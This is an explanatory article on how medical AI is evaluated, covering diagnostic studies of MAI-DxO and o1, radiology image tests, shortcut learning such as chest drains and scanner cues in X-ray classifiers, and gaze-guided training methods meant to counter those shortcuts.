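A high score also measures performance only on the questions in the test. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from HealthBench and five other collections. Of these, 5.5 percent were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39 percent of visits to US doctors' offices. Only 0.6 percent included text copied from a medical record.

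### Cases with a confirmed diagnosis

In two studies published in *Science* in 2026, models did better than physicians on cases with a known final diagnosis.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs a language model in several roles, which propose diagnoses and debate which test to order next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the exercise Microsoft built for it from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Another language model has the full case and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for.

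In the October 2026 results, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal cases and physicians 36.1 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3 percent and physicians 46.8 percent. The physicians could consult reference materials, but they were generalists working alone. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison included neither.

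Some of the diagnoses used to grade the emergency cases were wrong. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18 percent. If the unreviewed records were wrong equally often, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82 percent on them. The clinicians may have reviewed the more doubtful records, in which case the overall error rate is lower. Even at 18 percent, these errors could explain the whole gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians only if the AI had matched nearly all of the wrong diagnoses while the physicians gave the right ones.

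The other study tested OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave an early version, o1-preview, 143 cases from the same journal. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3 percent of cases and had it first in 52 percent. The model might have seen some of these cases in pretraining. Its list included the right diagnosis in 79.8 percent of cases from before its training data ended and 73.5 percent of later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

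The researchers also took the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and asked o1 and two internal medicine physicians for up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. The table shows how often their lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
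| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

According to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the answers came from two other physicians, who read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. Their initial scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, matched for only 54 percent of the lists, so the results still depend on judgement. But the two scorers knew how each patient's illness had turned out, which neither o1 nor the physicians it was compared with could know.

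A model can also score higher than physicians on a rubric that physicians wrote. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on five cases about treatment decisions, using scoring rubrics that drew on 25 experts. Its median score was 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for physicians using conventional resources. The rubrics combine what many experts would want in an answer, and a single physician rarely thinks of all of it.

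### How a model gets ahead of its teachers

A model can also pool knowledge that no single physician has, so averaging out random errors is only part of the explanation. Suppose ten physicians can each recognise 40 percent of rare diseases, independently of one another. Only 17 percent of the diseases would be recognised by a majority of the ten, but 99.4 percent would be recognised by at least one. If the physicians who recognise a disease publish descriptions of it, a model trained on all their papers could identify nearly all the diseases.

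Pooling should help a model most against generalists and least against the specialist who wrote the paper, so the lack of specialists in the MAI-DxO comparison matters. Pooling also depends on somebody having noticed the sign and described it, so reading would not teach a model about a subtle cancer that every radiologist overlooks.

By listing candidate diseases, comparing each with the findings and looking for a test that would separate them, a model can draw on knowledge it has but doesn't use in a quick answer. MAI-DxO organises existing models without retraining them, so its results give some idea of the effect of reasoning. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 46.4 percent of the journal cases alone and nearly 69 percent within MAI-DxO. GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9 percent alone and gained only about four points with MAI-DxO. On the emergency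 cases, MAI-DxO brought no significant improvement, so most of its lead over physicians there came from the underlying model.

A developer can also have the model attempt a case many times and reward the attempts that reach the confirmed diagnosis, which strengthens whatever led to it. If 10 of 100 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.1. A common form of this training subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so it pushes the model towards each right attempt with a weight of 0.9 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.1. Over many rounds, the rare right answer can become the model's usual answer, even if most physicians would have given a different one.

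If none of the 100 attempts is right, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the case. The developer also needs confirmed diagnoses, which exist mainly for patients a doctor decided to investigate. Both *Science* studies tested finished models, so neither can show how much of the models' success came from such rewards.

### What the model still takes from clinicians

Even a model that reasons better than physicians may depend on what they chose to record. At triage, o1 received a nurse's notes, including a presumptive diagnosis, and later it also received the treating doctors' assessments. If nobody asked about a symptom, neither o1 nor the physicians it was compared with could take it into account. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*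 that the models are very good at integrating information a physician has gathered, but not at examining a patient or hearing hesitation in a voice.

MAI-DxO chooses its own questions, which removes some of this dependence. But the answers still come from a file that clinicians compiled, and if the file lacks the requested information, the simulation may make it up.

A diagnosis already in the notes can also mislead a model through anchoring, which means giving too much weight to early information and too little to later contrary evidence. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes on Performance* gives an example from its study of the model's mistakes on internal medicine questions. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and the ECG shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signals. A model that anchors on the epilepsy answers "seizure" despite the ECG.

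The study's categories of error come from research on human thinking, and a model can give the same answer as an anchored doctor for different reasons. A stronger test presents the same case with and without the misleading suggestion. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* ran this test with simulated patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across the six models tested, 47 to 81 percent of the errors matched the patient's wrong diagnosis, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

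All six models are old, and the stronger ones were less suggestible, so current models may be less suggestible too. The experiment also can't show where this tendency came from. The models may have learned it from doctors' writing or from ratings that favoured agreeable answers.

### Hard radiology images

General-purpose models have had more trouble with images than with written cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked four radiologists, four trainees and a group of models for a single diagnosis on each of 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The radiologists averaged 83 percent and the trainees 45 percent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30 percent.

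The researchers ran these tests in August 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five they tested, so the scores do not show what current models can do. In the more recent chest X-ray comparison described earlier, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were still worse than radiologists at spotting support devices.

Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer made little difference to its accuracy on the exam. Longer reasoning can help a model weigh findings that someone has already put into words, but it helps less if the model has missed a finding in the image.

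The exam's design also favours radiologists. Two radiologists chose only cases with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The exam therefore could not test whether a model can read images that radiologists find ambiguous.

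## How shortcuts form even when the labels are right

A model can learn the wrong thing from labels that are all correct. A label gives the answer for an image but not the reason for it, and training only compares the model's score with that answer. Using any image feature that helps predict the label reduces the model's training error, whether the feature is a sign of the disease, a tube or a letter in the corner of the film. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that nothing in training leads a model to ignore such a feature if it can detect it.

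A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A model that relies on one makes mistakes when circumstances change, even if clinicians labeled the training data correctly.

### The chest drain

The best-known shortcut involves pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. If they take another X-ray while some air remains, it is correctly labelled "pneumothorax present", but it also shows the drain.

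The drain is much easier to see than the thin edge of the collapsed lung. Developers often widen this difference by shrinking the films. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reduced each film to 224 by 224 pixels. They warn that this practice discards useful findings and can make a network rely more on other cues.

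Kina and Petersen built training sets in which 75 percent of the films with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25 percent of the films without one. For 2,000 films, half of them with a pneumothorax, that gives:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 750 | 250 |
| No drain | 250 | 750 |

A rule that calls a film positive whenever it shows a drain is right on 1,500 of the 2,000 films, or 75 percent, without using the appearance of the lungs. It is also right on 75 percent of the films without a drain, but only because it calls them all negative, so it misses all 250 untreated pneumothoraces. These patients need the diagnosis most. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, according to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues,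 2019).

A model that has learned nothing gives every film a score of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. If it learns only to give films with a drain a score of 0.75 and all others 0.25, the penalty falls to 0.56. Learning to recognise the edge of the lung would lower the penalty further, but the drain remains useful wherever that edge is faint.

Suppose a film shows a lung appearance that is twice as common with a pneumothorax as without one. If the film also shows a drain, the odds of a pneumothorax are 2 × 750/250, or 6 to 1, so the best score is 0.86. If it doesn't, the odds are 2 × 250/750, or 2 to 3, so the best score is 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags the treated patient but not the untreated one, although their lungs look the same.

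Both scores are correct for the training set, where most films without a drain show no pneumothorax. But patients arriving at an emergency department have not had time to receive a drain, so its absence is not evidence that the lung is intact. If half of these patients had a pneumothorax, as in the training set, the score should be 0.67.

### How much models rely on the drain

Kina and Petersen tested a standard network in two ways. When all the films with a pneumothorax had drains and none of the others did, its AUC was 0.995. When only the films without a pneumothorax had drains, its AUC fell to 0.23, far worse than chance, because in 77 percent of pairs it scored the film with only a drain above the film with only a pneumothorax.

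The test set had only 100 films. The researchers also kept only films that a drain-detecting program classified with high confidence, so the drains were probably easier to see than usual.

Shortcuts also affect foundation models, which developers first train on very large and varied datasets. Kina and Petersen kept two medical foundation models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of each. The AUCs were about 0.89 and 0.90 when the drain pointed to the right answer, but 0.57 and 0.64 when it pointed to the wrong one.

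Drains and disease can occur together even more consistently in a real collection than in Kina and Petersen's training sets. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used 4,758 films from a public collection, half of them with a pneumothorax. Chest drains appeared on 74 percent of the positive films and 11 percent of the negative ones, so the drain-only rule would have been right on 81 percent of all the films.

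Li and colleagues then looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. The best of eight foundation models detected 97 percent of those with a tube on the film. When the researchers trained only a final layer, none of the eight did better than guessing on those without a tube. After they retrained the whole network, the best model detected 72 percent of the cases without a tube.

Another of the study's results makes it unlikely that the treated pneumothoraces were simply easier to see. When outlining the trapped air, a task in which a tube is much less help, every model did poorly on these small cases with or without a tube. The best network's Dice score was 0.25 with a tube and 0.31 without.

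Models trained on written reports instead of labels are also better at finding pneumothoraces when there is a drain. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained to match medical images with text. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance on pneumothorax in another collection, so its result doesn't show robustness.

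Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (August 2026) examined one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* They attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths of its image network and trained them to detect pneumothorax. The last classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without.

That small gap doesn't rule out reliance on the drain. Each group seems to have included films with and without a pneumothorax, all with the same drain status, so a rule based only on the drain would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

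Pedersen and colleagues also measured how far the scores moved from 0.5 at each depth. The scores for films with a pneumothorax moved sharply only in the last few of the network's 16 blocks. In other researchers' earlier experiments, artificial shortcuts confined to one spot, such as a red square, had emerged at a similar depth, but a real sign of disease confined to one spot might emerge there too. Some of the drain labels were also wrong. A program had assigned them for the films without a pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five films that the researchers inspected. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a drain shortcut than the comparison by Sourget and colleagues.

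### Where shortcuts come from

Drains are one of many possible cues. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists others, including several of the examples below.

| Origin of the cue | Examples | Why it predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Chest drain | Doctors treat people who have the disease |
| A clinician's suspicion | Monitor leads, portable scanner, urgent request | Staff watch and scan patients differently when they are worried about them |
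| Clinicians' marks | Calipers, side markers, ink on the skin | Staff mark what they want to measure, identify or remove |
| Hospital and scanner | Image texture, a hospital's style of lettering | Some hospitals and wards have sicker patients |
| Another condition | Blurring of an MRI scan by a tremor | The two conditions often occur together, or one causes the other |

Treatment, suspicion and marks all result from clinicians' work, and they can predict disease better when the clinicians are more skilled. When doctors are better at detecting pneumothorax, more of the patients who have one will also have a chest drain. A dermatologist with good judgement draws ink around the moles that turn out to be melanomas. Neither choosing better labellers nor checking every label against pathology removes these cues.

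The last row of the table is less clear-cut. Parkinson's disease can cause the tremor that blurs a scan, so the blur is a real effect of the disease. It becomes a shortcut if the model also predicts Parkinson's in patients who moved for another reason.

### Signs that a clinician was worried

Hospital staff often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to associate these scanners with pneumonia. This shortcut might also work in other hospitals, because they use portable scanners in the same way, but the network's predictions would mostly reflect what the staff already suspected.

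*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested how much of this background a network can detect. Networks given only hip X-rays identified the scanner model almost perfectly. They also predicted whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority (AUC 0.79) about as well as they predicted a fracture (0.78).

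The researchers then compared patients with fractures to similar patients without them. When the two groups had similar ages, symptoms and other personal characteristics, the fracture network's AUC fell to 0.67. When the scanner, priority and other details of their care were also similar, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about the fracture itself.

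Networks don't always depend on such cues. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on another team's hip fracture network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer details for matching those patients, but the result suggests that a network can learn to recognise the fracture even when other cues are available.

In February 2026, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for shortcuts in models that take both images and text. Their method starts with about 20,000 common words and some medical terms:

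1. A separate program scores how well each image matches each word.
2. For each word, the researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that rises and falls with those scores.
3. They calculate how much the model's answer would change if that pattern became slightly stronger.

When the task was to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the most influential concepts. The images that best matched it showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor thought the patient was ill.

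In tests on artificial images with a planted misleading cue, the method identified the direction of the cue's effect 92 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a method that used only the correlation between cue and answer. The new method could not reliably detect cues that depended on an object's position. The words can also be misleading. In photographs of skin, "tattoo" and "purpura", a kind of bleeding under the skin, both turned out to refer to surgical ink.

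### Marks made by clinicians

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a mole they plan to remove. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied how this ink affects a network that detects melanoma, using three sets of images, each with 130 moles or melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to flag more harmless moles.

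Janizek and colleagues confirmed a similar effect in OpenFlamingo, a small, openly available model, by adding blue and purple dots to artificial images of skin. The dots raised the model's estimate of the chance of cancer on dark skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on light skin only when it had no examples. A model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore change with the prompt, without retraining.

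X-rays carry marks too, such as the letters that distinguish left from right. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study of 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. A radiologist inspected heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network, and found that they highlighted the markers in 89 percent of 500 test images. A network trained on the markers alone distinguished abnormal X-rays from normal ones with an AUC of 0.638, perhaps because different departments use different markers.

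Covering the markers raised the main network's AUC only from 0.844 to 0.857, so a shortcut that stands out on a heatmap may have done little harm. The harm may also appear only when the marks are missing. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that a network trained to recognise front-view X-rays became significantly less accurate when they removed the text from the films.

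Lin and colleagues also found shortcuts in organ outlining, where they might seem less likely because a mark in the corner does not show where the organ's edge is. During a pregnancy scan, the operator finds the right view, freezes the picture and adds text and calipers, the small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. The researchers trained a network on 80 percent of 3,775 such pictures from a screening collection. They tested it on a separate 10 percent, first with the marks and then after software had erased them.

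| View | Dice score with marks | Dice score without marks | Overlap between outlines of one frozen picture, before and after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Fetal abdomen | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Fetal thigh bone | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mother's cervix | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The last column comes from 110 video recordings and is the most direct evidence. Only the marks change in a frozen picture, so a network that didn't use them would draw the same outline every time and score 1. Erasing the marks with software is a less direct test because it might damage the picture in other ways. The shortcut matters because a tool that outlines organs during a live scan has to work before the operator has added any marks.

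The way clinicians frame a picture can also create a shortcut. In a public collection of skin photographs, the mole or other abnormality is usually near the centre. Lin and colleagues found that a network trained on these photographs often failed to outline abnormalities near the edge. The network adds a border of zeros around each image. This border lets it identify pixels close to the edge, which were almost always healthy skin in the training photographs.

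### Hospitals and scanners

Zech and colleagues combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2 percent did. Ranking the films by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the film more than 99.9 percent of the time, from both the side markers and most other regions of the image.

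A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined. When it was tested on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

To isolate the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at each, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on films from the same hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 on films from Indiana.

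Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department films from ward films every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Hidden subgroups

A standard test usually misses a shortcut because the test films come from the same source as the training films and contain the same cues. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this early on with a network trained on the NIH's public X-ray collection to detect pneumothorax. Its overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

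The researchers call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a single label covers unrecorded subgroups on which the model performs very differently. In their test set, 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall result.

Even without a shortcut, a model can perform worse on a hidden subgroup of cases. The hip fracture network that kept its AUC of 0.99 in Badgeley and colleagues' test detected 98 percent of all fractures but only 90 percent of the subtle ones.

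Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. They can also review a model's errors, as the radiologist did here, though they may not notice the pattern. Or a program can sort the test images into clusters that the model treats as similar. For pneumothorax, 17 percent of films had drains in a cluster with many errors, compared with 84 percent in a cluster with few. On X-rays of arms and hands, clustering did not separate the subgroups usefully.

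Developers still usually look for failures by comparing groups in the patient records, such as men and women, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Such comparisons cannot reveal a failure that depends on something the records leave out, such as how a scanner processed the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information developers have often doesn't match the groups in which models fail.

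### Shortcuts compared with inherited errors

A model that inherits a reading error follows clinicians' reasoning, including its mistakes, while a model that uses a shortcut departs from that reasoning. For example, two models could miss the same small pneumothorax, one because it learned from radiologists who overlook such cases, and the other because it relies on the presence of a chest drain, even though it learned from correct labels.

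| | Inherited reading error | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels on similar films | Mostly wrong | Right |
| Would radiologists tend to miss it too? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Effect of correcting the labels | Removes the cause | Leaves the cause in place |
| Test that reveals the problem | Better reference standard | Films on which the cue and the disease do not occur together |

Correcting random label errors can even make a shortcut match the training labels more often. If a fifth of the labels in the drain example were wrong at random, the drain-only rule would match 65 percent of them. With every label corrected, it matches 75 percent. The real signs of disease also become better predictors, so the model may still improve overall, but correct labels alone don't train it to rely on the lung rather than the drain.

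A radiologist who checks the film is more likely to catch the shortcut model's mistake, because the edge of the lung may be easy to see. Radiologists know that a drain is not a pneumothorax, but a yes-or-no label doesn't include that distinction. Some developers therefore also show the model where clinicians look.

Wrong labels and shortcuts can affect the same patient. If every doctor overlooks a pneumothorax, the film gets the wrong label and the patient gets no drain. A later CT scan might lead someone to correct the label, but the film would still show no drain, and a model that relies on drains would probably miss the pneumothorax too.

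## Showing a model where clinicians look

Attention guidance gives a model some of the information that a yes-or-no label leaves out. A clinician either outlines the relevant area or reads the film while an eye tracker records where their eyes rest. Software blurs those resting points into a gaze map, which is brightest where the clinician looked longest. Training then pushes the model to use the outlined or brightest areas. Once trained, the model usually needs only the film.

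### Hiding what readers did not view

The bluntest method is to remove everything except the areas clinicians looked at most. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. The network keeps the 49 of 196 patches that the radiologist looked at most and sets the rest to zero. The last layer brings back all 196 to preserve the overall layout, so a marker in a hidden corner can still affect the answer.

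Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, weaken the links between patches instead. Their graph network connects each patch to its nearest neighbours and passes information along the connections. The distance from patch *i* to patch *j* is

distance = difference in appearance + 3*g*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)²

where *g* is the patch's value on the gaze map. If *g* is 0.9 for a patch that the reader studied and 0.1 for one in the corner, gaze adds 1.73 to the distance from the first to the second, but only 0.19 in the other direction. The studied patch therefore draws mainly on other studied patches. A second network learns to predict the gaze map from the film, so nobody has to track a reader's eyes for new patients.

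### Penalising a mismatched attention map

Other methods leave the film whole and change the loss. An attention map gives each part of the image a number for how much the model draws on it, and training compares this map with the clinician's:

total loss = diagnosis loss + α × map loss

The diagnosis loss is standard cross-entropy. The weight α sets how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a better map. With α at 0.5, a change that raises the map loss by 0.1 lowers the total loss only if it cuts the diagnosis loss by more than 0.05. If α is zero, the map loss has no effect, and if α is very high, the model learns to produce the right map whether or not it gets the diagnosis right.

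Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, compare the map with outlines of the disease:

map loss = 1 − 2 × overlap / (area of map + area of outline + *w* × area wrongly highlighted)

Suppose the model highlights 40 patches, the outline covers 20, and they share 15. Without the last term, the loss would be 1 − 30/60, or 0.50. With *w* at 1, the 25 wrongly highlighted patches raise it to 0.65. Shu and colleagues set both *w* and α to 1. They also add a term that penalises the model for producing similar maps for different diseases, which requires no clinician input.

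Gaze maps are vaguer than outlines, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, treat them as probabilities. Their system, CoGaze, learns from X-rays and written reports, plus a few recordings of radiologists who spoke while they read. For each stretch of speech, the model calculates how well the words match each patch of the X-ray. The loss measures the difference between these scores and where the radiologist was looking at the time. Patches count less the farther they are from the centre of the gaze.

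### Penalising sensitivity to marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, work from the opposite direction. An expert marks the pixels that should not matter, and training penalises the model if changing them would change its answer. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss is

cross-entropy + λ × the sum, over all marked pixels, of (∂/∂*x* Σ ln *p*)²

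Here *x* is the brightness of a marked pixel, and Σ ln *p* is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. The derivative measures how fast that sum changes as the pixel brightens slightly. If the sum doesn't change, the pixel adds nothing to the loss. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding sensitivity to relevant pixels instead, but nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be.

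Developers normally choose a weight such as λ by trying several and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-back cases. That fails here because the held-back cases usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. A λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but when λ was far too high, the model did no better than guessing.

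A test of the method used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with a grey square added to a corner of each image. The shade of the square revealed the digit during training but was random during testing. An ordinary network read 55 percent of the test digits correctly, compared with 96 percent when trained and tested on digits without squares. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network performed as well as it had on the digits without them.

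### What the gaze studies measured

Randomizing the shades of the grey squares directly tests whether a model relies on them as a shortcut, because a model that still used them would fail. The medical studies behind these methods mostly reported accuracy on images from the same collection as the training images, and showed example attention maps.

| Method | Without guidance | With guidance | Evidence about shortcuts |
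|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze-guided transformer (2022) | Accuracy 83.1% on mammograms, 81.2% on chest X-rays | 92.8% and 85.6% | Researchers inspected attention maps |
| Gaze-directed graph network (2024) | Accuracy 83.2% on chest X-rays | 87.2% | Example maps and patch connections |
| Hybrid method (2025) | AUC 0.881 | 0.884 with outlines alone, 0.893 with both added terms | Example maps |
| CoGaze (2026) | F1 of findings in generated reports 0.507 | 0.522 | Example maps |

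Some of these gains are fragile. The transformer's gain on mammograms was from 69 to 77 correctly classified images out of 83, and its AUC on chest X-rays did not improve. The hybrid method's AUC was 0.893 even with only the term that needs no clinician, so the outlines did not raise it, though they may have raised F1 slightly. CoGaze improved with gaze recordings for only 1,711 of 240,422 images, which is encouraging because few hospitals record eye movements.

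A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has dropped a shortcut, because test films from the same source usually contain the same cue. A model that stops using the cue may score lower. Guidance can also raise accuracy for unrelated reasons. For example, hiding three quarters of every image leaves a network less to memorise from a small collection. Ma and colleagues partly checked for this by hiding patches according to the network's own attention map instead of the radiologist's gaze. Accuracy on mammograms stayed at 83.1 percent, so the choice of patches mattered. This shows that gaze helps the network find useful areas, but it doesn't show that the network had been using a shortcut.

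To assess shortcuts, the researchers relied on inspecting the maps. They judged that guidance had clearly improved the map for 264 of 410 mammograms, and they classed 151 of those as corrected shortcuts. They made these judgements themselves. The whole collection contains 410 mammograms, so the count seems to include images from training.

### Reversing the shortcut in chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this directly on real X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one experiment, 90 percent of the training films with an enlarged heart came from one collection and 10 percent from another, and the proportions were reversed in the test films. A second experiment used the same design for pneumonia and the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. The "relevant area"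 was a circle that excluded the film's edges in the first experiment, and boxes around the pneumonia in the second.

The table gives AUCs for ordinary training and four kinds of guidance. The "no shortcut" columns come from matching experiments in which the cue did not predict the disease.

| Training | Enlarged heart, cue reversed | Enlarged heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, cue reversed | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
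|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the area | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Penalise different internal activity for the full and scrambled film | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GradMask, a later sensitivity penalty | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Guidance can reduce reliance on a shortcut. In the pneumonia experiment, the best method raised the AUC from 0.20, far worse than chance, to 0.68, but the method that had worked perfectly on the grey squares had no effect. The two most effective methods for pneumonia also lowered performance when there was no shortcut to remove, one of them to chance level.

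Viviano and colleagues also measured how well each network's attention map overlapped the relevant area. The method that raised the pneumonia AUC to 0.68 reduced the overlap from 0.05 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GradMask improved the overlap to 0.08, but its AUC was no better than chance. A developer who chose between the two by their maps would have picked GradMask. The researchers had expected better maps to go with better performance on new data, but they came to doubt that maps can diagnose the problem at all. They used a small network, a few thousand films and extreme reversals, and results varied a lot between training runs, so milder shortcuts might produce different results.

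### GazeRIB and panels of readers

Most gaze studies use one reader or merge several readers' gaze into a single map. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the number of readers matters. Five radiologists and three trainees each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. For each reading, software darkened a copy of the X-ray except for circles around the points where the reader's eyes rested. The circles were larger for longer looks and faded out towards the edge. This produced 5,685 darkened copies of the 80 X-rays.

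The researchers first trained the whole network on the darkened copies to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). They then froze all but the final layers and retrained those on the 80 original films, because the finished network would have to read complete films.

They compared 13 versions: no gaze, each of the eight readers alone, and four panels. They trained each version ten times with each of seven network designs, for a total of 910 models. The evaluation set was 2,897 other films from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, graded by different readers. Each run used a fifth of these films to decide when to stop training. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four grades. The AUC columns show the change from training without gaze, in hundredths.

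| Gaze used | Macro F1, Emory | AUC, Emory | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | – | – | – |
| One reader (average of eight) | 33.0% | +1.60 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | 37.0% | +4.70 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 36.5% | +4.33 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists and a trainee | 36.5% | +4.12 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | 38.6% | +5.90 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

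Gaze data from every panel of readers produced a statistically significant improvement in macro F1 at Emory, of 5.3 to 7.5 points. No single reader's gaze improved macro F1 significantly, although two readers' gaze significantly improved AUC. Using three readers gave roughly three quarters of the benefit of using eight.

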